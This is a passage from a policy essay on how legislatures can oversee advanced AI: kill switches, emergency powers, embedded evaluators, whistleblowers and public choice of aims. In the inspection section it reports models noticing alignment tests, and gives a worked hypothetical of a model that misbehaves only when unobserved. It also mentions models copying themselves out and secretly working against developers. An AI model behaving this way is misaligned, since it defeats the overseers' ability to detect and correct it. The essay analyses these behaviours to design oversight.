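| What officials would monitor | Computing power for training and running AI | Chip production, all but the smallest clusters, and some research | Which customers use certain data centres |
| Whom it binds | Developers, data centre owners and chip makers | Member states, then their companies and researchers | Chip suppliers and data centre operators, and indirectly Chinese developers |
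| What it limits | How powerful anyone's AI may be | How powerful anyone's AI may be, at a much lower level | Who may use the chips |

The American rule shows that access to computing power constrains AI developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. But the rule does not stop an American company from training a dangerous model. It also took effect as an "interim final rule", which an agency can issue before the public has commented. Congress had authorised export controls in general, so voters had in a sense agreed in advance, though only in very broad terms.

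### Resilience and its limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, oppose attempts to keep powerful AI from spreading. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools even when the tools improve quickly. They think attempts to restrict AI will fail as training gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it. They also think these attempts would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and make society more fragile, because if everyone depends on two or three models, a flaw in one affects a large part of the economy.

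Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents. They think most defences belong close to the harm. An AI model can't easily distinguish an email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but a mail filter can block fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. They want governments to hire technical staff, collect reports of incidents and help defenders adopt AI. Almost none of this requires monitoring private computers, and a legislature can drop a measure that doesn't work.

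Resilience also improves as training gets cheaper. By the time a hobbyist can match a model that once cost $500 million, hospitals and software companies should have much better models to defend themselves with. This addresses many of the worries about the lower rows of the cost table, but only where defence can keep up with attack.

Some harms leave no time to adapt. Bostrom points out that there might be only hours or days of warning if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published result into a weapon. A new pathogen can spread around the world before anyone has manufactured a vaccine. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 are a milder version of this problem, because replacing the affected systems will take years. Limits on computing power would not have stopped leading American companies from discovering those weaknesses, but they could delay the next person who tries to repeat the discovery.

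Governments can sometimes control a different bottleneck. Someone with a dangerous model at home still needs DNA to make a pathogen. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply it, so that nobody would need their own synthesis machine. The police could then watch those companies rather than millions of computers. An AI that does damage entirely through computer networks doesn't depend on such a supplier, so defenders would have to fix security flaws in those networks in advance.

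Limits on large clusters are therefore most useful for gaining time. If the cost figures are about right, the limits would work for perhaps five years after the first dangerous model, and a government that used those years to work on vaccines, DNA screening and safer software might never need to inspect anyone's home computer. If it wasted those years, and the danger was as great as Bostrom fears, voters would have to choose between general surveillance and a serious risk of catastrophe. Ayres advised having the same argument about plutonium before it was in circulation.

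## Decisions that may come too fast for legislatures

Some decisions about AI leave no time for debate. If a model starts breaking into hospital computers, somebody has to stop it before Congress can meet. People who want to leave AI to a few experts often cite emergencies like this, then apply the same argument to decisions that take weeks or years.

| Time available | Typical decision | Who can decide in that time | How the public can control it |
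|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Stopping a model that malfunctions or that someone has stolen | An officer on duty or an automatic system | A law passed beforehand and a review afterwards |
| Weeks | Whether to release a new model | A regulator, or occasionally a legislature | A law that sets the standard for release |
| Months to years | Whether to let AI speed up its own development | A legislature | A vote, and perhaps an election first |

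An emergency rules out a vote only if it requires a response within minutes or hours. A frightened legislature can act within weeks. In 2008, Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue in two weeks, even though the House voted down the first version. But haste reduces scrutiny. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, a long surveillance law that many members had no time to read.

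Congress couldn't hold a careful vote on every new model, but it can set a standard and have officials test each model against it, as it does with drugs. Developers hurry to release models mostly for commercial reasons, and a law that made them all wait for the same tests would remove much of the pressure to rush.

### How long legislatures have

It is harder to say how much time there is to decide whether AI should speed up its own development. Developers already use their current models to help build the next ones. If better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress could outrun any parliament. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement and its extreme form an intelligence explosion. (It is also the prospect behind the British prime minister Andy Burnham's call in November 2026 for humans to keep control of AI.)

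KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research but did none of it by itself. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic check screened each action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the check blocked over 21,000, far more than any committee could have considered.

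METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a few legislators should be able to read it before Congress votes on whether to slow AI down.

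METR's report changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their methods give dates for replacing the best researchers that range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even the member of the group who expected this soonest had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had also moved the forecast date for AI replacing a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

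Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and that his median date for full automation is 2040. He sees too little evidence that AI could keep speeding up research for long with a fixed supply of chips and data.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the Congress elected in November 2026 is the last one that can act before AI takes over AI research. If AI research isn't fully automated until 2040, voters will choose six more Congresses first, starting in November 2028.

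A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only if specified conditions are met, without deciding which forecast is right. For example, if AI came to lead more than half of a developer's research, or independent evaluators found that progress had reached three times its old pace, the developer would have to stop training more capable models until Congress voted. If Erdil is right, such a law would do nothing for years and do very little harm. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which is compatible with deciding now what would justify a pause later.

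Anthropic should find this hard to oppose, since according to The Decoder it believes the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as wanting to give society "an opportunity to decide how to use this information". A developer could evade the law by redefining what it means for AI to "lead" a project, so the trigger should also include a measure that is harder to manipulate, such as computing power, which Anthropic suggests is among the easiest inputs to verify.

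### Emergency powers and how they end

Democracies have long dealt with emergencies by deciding beforehand who may act, what they may do and when they must stop. In the Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator, normally at the Senate's request, for a particular danger such as an invasion. The dictator had to step down when the job was done or after six months, whichever came first. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus gave up the office after sixteen days. The safeguard failed in 82 BC, when Sulla became dictator with no time limit, and Julius Caesar later took the office for life.

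John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino examined the Roman model in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). One strength of the model was that the person who declared the emergency did not receive the emergency powers. Ferejohn and Pasquino found that established democracies now seldom use the emergency clauses in their constitutions. Instead, their legislatures usually pass ordinary laws that give the executive temporary special powers, and then supervise how it uses them. But an emergency measure passed as an ordinary law can easily become permanent.

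In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter set out eleven conditions for emergency rule, and several apply well to AI. The people who will hold emergency powers should not decide when an emergency begins or ends. The law should provide for the end of those powers before anyone uses them. Officials should do no more than the danger requires and answer for their actions afterwards, and none of their measures should outlast the crisis.

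The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben doubted that such limits hold. He argued in *State of Exception* (2005) that emergency rule had become a normal way of governing. His starkest example is the decree that suspended civil liberties in Germany after the Reichstag fire of February 1933. The Nazis never repealed it, so the emergency legally lasted twelve years.

American experience partly supports Agamben. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. If emergencies lapsed unless Congress renewed them, Trump would have needed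 a majority in each chamber to continue his.

Expiry dates don't guarantee that a power will end. Congress put them on several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers and then extended those powers repeatedly. In 2015, however, a deadline forced another vote, and Congress stopped the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Most legislators would have had little idea what they were renewing if Edward Snowden hadn't already revealed the bulk collection.

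### Halting quickly and restarting slowly

Suppose a law lets any one of three officers order a temporary halt to a dangerous model. One works for the developer, one for a regulator and one for an independent evaluator. Restarting the model requires five votes from a separate seven-member panel, which must meet within 72 hours.

Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each officer misses a real danger 20 per cent of the time and halts a harmless model 5 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, all three miss the same danger only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³), but at least one of them halts a harmless model about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³). The law could reduce these wrong halts by requiring more than one officer to agree to a halt, but the officers would then miss more dangers.

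| Officers who must agree | Real dangers missed | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The best rule depends on how often alarms are real and how much a wrong halt costs. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 alarms are real. Letting one officer act, instead of requiring two, stops about ten more real dangers and causes about 1,340 more wrong halts, or about 140 for each extra danger stopped. If a wrong halt costs $1 million, the one-officer rule is worthwhile when a missed danger would do more than $140 million of damage. A possible catastrophe would easily meet that threshold, but a chatbot that insults its users would not, so the law should limit the one-officer rule to severe dangers.

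The calculation is too optimistic if all three officers rely on the same monitoring software, because they might then miss the same dangers. Rost adds that an override must not require abilities its holders lack. An officer who has to understand a model's reasoning before stopping it may never be able to stop it. It would be better to let officers act on warning signs they can recognise, such as a model trying to copy itself to outside computers.

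The officers' authority should expire after 72 hours, but the model should stay off until the panel approves a restart. An ordinary expiry date on the shutdown would be dangerous, because the model would come back on if the panel deadlocked. The developer could appeal to a court after, say, 30 days, so that three members could not block a restart indefinitely.

A missile launch can't be split up this way, because the fast step is irreversible. With a model, the step that may be irreversible is the restart, which can wait for a wider vote.

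Some halts could still do lasting harm, such as to patients in a hospital that depended on the model. An enemy who knew the rules might even fake signs of danger to provoke a halt. Keeping an older, well-tested model ready to take over would reduce these risks. The off switch also can't stop stolen weights from running on a thief's computers. Officials would have to find those computers or cut their connections.

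A halt may also help a rival. If Chinese developers are 90 days behind American ones, as some estimates suggest, stopping all American frontier development for three days would use up a thirtieth of the lead, and stopping for three months would use up all of it. Restarting wouldn't restore the lead. A long national pause therefore needs a decision by the legislature, and preferably an agreement with the rival, but a brief halt to one model does not.

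### Faster public regulators

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, addresses the decisions that would have to be made fastest. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. By late November Lieu had joined the House Democratic leadership and wanted the shutdown powers passed before the new Congress met, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

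But the secretary of homeland security serves at the president's pleasure, so a president could use a shutdown to punish a company that had defied him. By Rossiter's standard, someone outside the department should decide when a shutdown ends.

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, also wants rules to be made faster. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), she argues that industry influence and slow procedure were already undermining the usual method, in which Congress passes a vague law and an expert agency works out the details. The Supreme Court has since weakened the agencies further by letting the president dismiss most of their heads and telling judges not to defer to the agencies' reading of the law.

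She would put specific duties and firm deadlines in the statute, with default rules that take effect if the regulator misses a deadline. Developers would have to prove that a model met safety standards, and independent testers would check. A new agency would have its own funding, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules.

The automatic defaults are the most promising part of the plan. Companies often gain when a regulator is late, because the rules don't bind them yet. Kornbluh cites hazardous waste law, where Congress reversed that incentive in 1984. It banned the burial of untreated hazardous waste from certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. This gave companies with waste to bury a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished the last main set in May 1990, the month of the final deadline.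 For AI, the default could be a ban on training any model above a certain amount of computing power until the standards were ready.

A fixed limit of that kind would soon be out of date. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years a developer could stay within the limit and still match a model that once needed eight times as much. Congress could lower the limit on a schedule, but it would have to resist companies that asked it to postpone each reduction, and they would press hardest just before it took effect.

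Speed matters even in setting standards. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. That is quick for a government, but if AI is now improving twice as fast as it used to, it will progress as much in those six months as it once did in a year.

Separate funding is less reliable than Kornbluh's plan suggests. Her model is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut off its funding. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that it needed no money for the next quarter. Independent funding protected the bureau from a hostile Congress but not from its own head. Lawsuits could help, because a judge can order a regulator to do what the statute requires, but a lawsuit that takes a year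 is too slow to stop a model that is already doing damage.

Any of these plans would need far more staff than the government has now. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

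## Keeping delegated experts answerable

A regulator with enough staff and money to act quickly would hold a lot of power, and its experts would know things that voters don't. Whether those experts are delegates or guardians depends on what the public can do about the experts' mistakes.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company that publishes a long safety report but takes no questions isn't yet accountable to the public.

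In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that an independent agency should pursue a goal only if the legislature can state the goal clearly, society's preferences about it are fairly settled, and politicians would be tempted to abandon it. The agency's tools should also be likely to work, and the agency should not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

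Together Bovens and Tucker suggest five conditions for delegation. A central bank meets them fairly well.

| Condition | The Bank of England, when it sets interest rates | Why an AI regulator would find it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | The government sets an inflation target, currently 2 per cent | There is no agreed figure for an acceptable risk of catastrophe |
| Disclosure | It publishes votes and minutes with each decision, and transcripts after eight years | Some of the evidence would help thieves and attackers |
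| Duty to explain | The governor writes an open letter when inflation misses the target by more than one point, and MPs question him | Legislators may be unable to judge a technical answer |
| Sanctions | Rate-setters serve fixed terms, and the government can decline to reappoint them | A mistake may stay hidden, or may be too large for any punishment to matter |
| Revocability | Parliament can rewrite the law, and the Treasury can take over in an extreme emergency | The state may come to depend on the experts and their systems |

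In October 2022 British inflation reached 11.1 per cent. The governor of the Bank of England had to write letters explaining himself and defend his record in Parliament. He kept his job, so the sanction was mild, but everybody who bought food could see that the Bank had missed its target, and they could argue about whether the Bank or the price of gas was to blame. But if an AI regulator wrongly approved a dangerous model and no harm followed, nobody would find out about the mistake.

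A legislature could try to set the regulator a numerical safety target. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets this goal by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies. AI has nothing similar. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models do well on some alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether their training just taught them to pass. She wants the evidence about risk to be public, because researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't examine.

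A powerful AI regulator with an unclear goal would be deciding how much danger people should live with, a decision Tucker would leave to elected politicians. The legislature could keep that decision and delegate narrower ones, such as whether a developer has guarded its model weights properly or run the required tests. The legislature would also need its own experts. Rost notes that delegation works only while those who delegate authority can monitor and assess the people they delegate it to, and that if they lose that ability, all the checks may fail together.

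### Legislators with access to secrets

In 1946 Congress put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of American nuclear technology and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and from 1954 the Defense Department did too. Unlike other joint committees, this one could send bills to both chambers, and it later gained a say over the commission's whole budget. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

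So elected officials knew the secrets and had the legal power to act on them. They used that power largely to get more nuclear technology built. Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee backed a nuclear-powered bomber that cost about $1 billion and had never flown on nuclear power when President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. In 1957 it promoted the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after a reactor accident.

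Several leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, including New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. Colleagues who hadn't seen the secret evidence could not easily argue with them. The commission also had a conflict, because the law required it both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe.

Doubts about reactor safety reached the public through hearings that the commission opened in 1972 on the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor core from melting. Citizens' groups cross-examined the witnesses, and some of the government's own scientists said they weren't confident that the systems would work. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving regulation to one agency and promotion to another, and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

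Until the 1970s, Congress preferred not to know much about the intelligence agencies. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall said there were things about the CIA's work he would rather not be told. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church revealed that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and that the FBI had tried to sabotage civil-rights groups. The Senate created a permanent committee to watch the agencies in 1976, and the House did so a year later. The law requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", the wording used in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

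A legislator who knows a secret can still be unable to do much about it. In 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so in public, and voters learned the truth three months later from Edward Snowden.

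The Senate committee did much better when it had staff and time. Its investigators went through more than six million pages of CIA records about the torture of prisoners, and in December 2014 it published a summary of about 500 pages. The committee was able to publish only after a long dispute about redactions, during which the CIA admitted searching computers the investigators were using.

A committee on AI would therefore need its own engineers, whom members could consult about anything they were shown, and a way to publish findings over the executive's objections. A different committee should handle funding for data centres. Rotating members would make capture less likely, but it can force them to leave just when they have learned the job. The Senate dropped its eight-year limit on intelligence committee service in 2004 for that reason. None of these measures would guarantee independence.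 The Joint Committee had a capable staff, but it still took outsiders with the right to cross-examine to get the doubts about reactor cooling on the record.

### The inspectors of 2026

The outsiders who saw most of the AI companies' secrets in 2026 were inspectors the companies had invited in. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. These tests also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model it runs, or what its staff do when they see something alarming.

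In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team had already begun eleven weeks at the company on 12 August, during which it worked roughly the hours of two or three full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October six METR employees had company equipment and workspace.

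METR found a discrepancy that the public could not have seen. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, though not yet twofold. METR could also read an unpublished version of that report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

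In May, a review by METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes.

It can, however, redact the evidence, as it did with much of the assessment of its research speed. METR was free to tell readers about the redactions and did, adding that they now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That is a respectable reason, but it will apply to more and more of the evidence as AI takes over more of the research. Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February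 to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was missing almost nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different job:

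- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well the company's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
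- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks all four were good choices but that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but says it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

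The critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

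METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI show how much the companies still control.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | METR, without a company veto | Transluce, but only about models that OpenAI has released |
| Who may redact | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information |
| Whether readers learn that redactions mattered | Yes | Yes |
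| Who pays | METR takes no fee, and Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who controls the access | Anthropic can refuse requests | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| How it can end | At Anthropic's discretion | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap because the public knows least about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will read them, but no elected official will.

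Other evaluators do take the companies' money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little reason to alarm them about the technology.

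In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and that some of them have social ties to AI company staff that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed those ties itself, and its review in May suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. Gyges's other argument is harder to answer. Anthropic can take back any authority METR has there, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

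The agency that supervises America's national banks also gets its money from the industry it oversees, through fees the banks must pay by law. A bank that dislikes a finding can't withhold its fee, so industry funding does less harm than it would if payment were voluntary. Congress could similarly fund AI evaluators through a compulsory levy, give them a legal right of entry, and require them to give their unredacted reports to a regulator or a committee. At present, evaluators can supply information to a forum in Bovens's sense, but no forum has the power to act on all of it.

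A public rule should also govern how much time a company gets to fix a fault before the finding is published. OpenAI asks for such time in its principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it mostly protects the company when the finding is that the company broke its own safety policy.

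### Employees who talk

Inspectors depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, a few weeks before its embedded programme began, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

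The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides may be partly right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, but it can enforce a legitimate rule in a way that scares everybody else. Outsiders can't settle the matter from two public statements. An independent tribunal might settle it if it could read the messages and question both sides, and good whistleblower laws provide such a tribunal.

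California's frontier AI law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to address it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the permitted recipients don't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer in another department who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, even though much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

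In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in 2025. It would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or dangers that AI poses to the public, even if no law had been broken. It would also stop employers from making them sign the protection away. The background to that last provision is that in 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their shares for criticising the company.

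Congress could improve the bill by also protecting employees who report complaints to accredited evaluators. Telling evaluators who already have permission to see a company's secrets is a much smaller security risk than telling a newspaper, and these evaluators can better judge whether a complaint is serious.

### When the model notices the inspection

The model could still mislead an inspector with full access and a guaranteed salary. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of test cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

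A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. But as a hypothetical worst case, suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations where it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. Inspectors run 1,000 tests. If the model suspected nothing in any of them, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be about one in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of them, only 40 tests could reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none would be about 67 per cent (0.99⁴⁰), so the inspectors would probably certify the model.

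A regulator that tells the public a model has passed 1,000 tests should therefore say in how many of them the model showed signs of suspecting it was being tested. That count is a minimum, since a model might suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning. Records of what the model did in ordinary work are better evidence, and embedded evaluators can ask for them. Apollo will assess claims at OpenAI that include the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use.

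A legislature has several ways to keep experts answerable. Each has a known weakness, and they work best if no single company can disable all of them.

| Instrument | Pressure it answers | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| A legal mandate with a limit on risk | Concentration | Nobody can yet measure reliably whether a model stays within the limit |
| Public hearings | Expertise | Clapper gave a false answer, and a senator who knew better could not correct it |
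| A legislative committee with access to secrets | Secrecy | The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted what it oversaw |
| Limited terms for committee members | Concentration | Members leave as soon as they understand the subject |
| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy and expertise | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Whistleblower protection | Secrecy | California's AI law leaves out most staff and all outside evaluators |
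| Tests of a model's behaviour | Expertise | The model may notice the test |
| The power to withdraw authority | Concentration | It is worth little once the state can't manage without the people or systems it would dismiss |

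## Putting the decisions to the public

Before a legislature can hold experts to a mandate, someone has to decide what the mandate should say. For very powerful AI, the big choices are whether to build it, how much risk to accept and who gains from it. In early October 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI believed that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. Citizens could make that choice instead, if someone put it to them as a question they could answer.

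### Aims for citizens, means for experts

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, through a process that gives everyone an equal say. The rest of the state should then work out how to achieve those aims. The choices must be definite enough to guide policy, so "AI should be safe" would be too vague. Citizens also cannot choose aims that contradict the values behind democracy, which would presumably rule out a vote to hand government permanently to an AI.

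Christiano gives a reason close to Dahl's, which is that a diverse society has no uncontroversial way of saying who is best at choosing its aims. Means are different because everybody already relies on other people's knowledge of them. In surveys, 30 to 60 per cent of people get basic questions about politics wrong. They do no better on questions about what is in their food or how their machines work, but they can still eat and drive.

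*The urban right to AI* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for AI in public spaces. Residents would have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would contribute within those limits.

*Values Only Voting* (2017), a critical summary from Bleeding Heart Libertarians, observes that Christiano limits what voters may vote on without limiting what the government may do. Citizens could still forbid inspections of home computers, even if experts thought them effective, because Christiano counts rights among the values that citizens choose. The lack of limits on government would be alarming if a government could instead call such inspections a mere means to safety.

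The division is harder to maintain when the right choice depends on a disputed fact. Suppose voters want to save as many lives as possible, and very powerful AI would produce cures that save 5 million people a year. Each year of delay would mean losing those lives, but it would also give researchers time to make the AI safer. With 8 billion people in the world, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 1,600 (5 million ÷ 8 billion). One expert thinks it would lower the chance by one in 1,000 and so recommends delay. Another thinks the figure is one in 3,000 and recommends against it. Both accept the voters' aim, so whoever chooses which expert to follow decides whether to delay.

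Voters could keep some of that decision by choosing a standard of proof. Criminal courts, for example, require proof beyond reasonable doubt. That standard reflects a view about how bad it is to jail an innocent person, which people can hold without understanding DNA testing. Voters could similarly decide whether developers must show that a model is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous, and how convincing the evidence has to be.

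Christiano admits that his model "seems incomplete". To control a society, people need to choose its aims and also have reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing them. That confidence takes knowledge, and richer and better-educated people tend to have more of it. He thinks unions and a stronger voice at work could spread that knowledge more evenly. With AI, even well-informed voters would have trouble judging this, because nobody can yet measure reliably whether a model stays within a limit on risk.

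### Citizens chosen by lot

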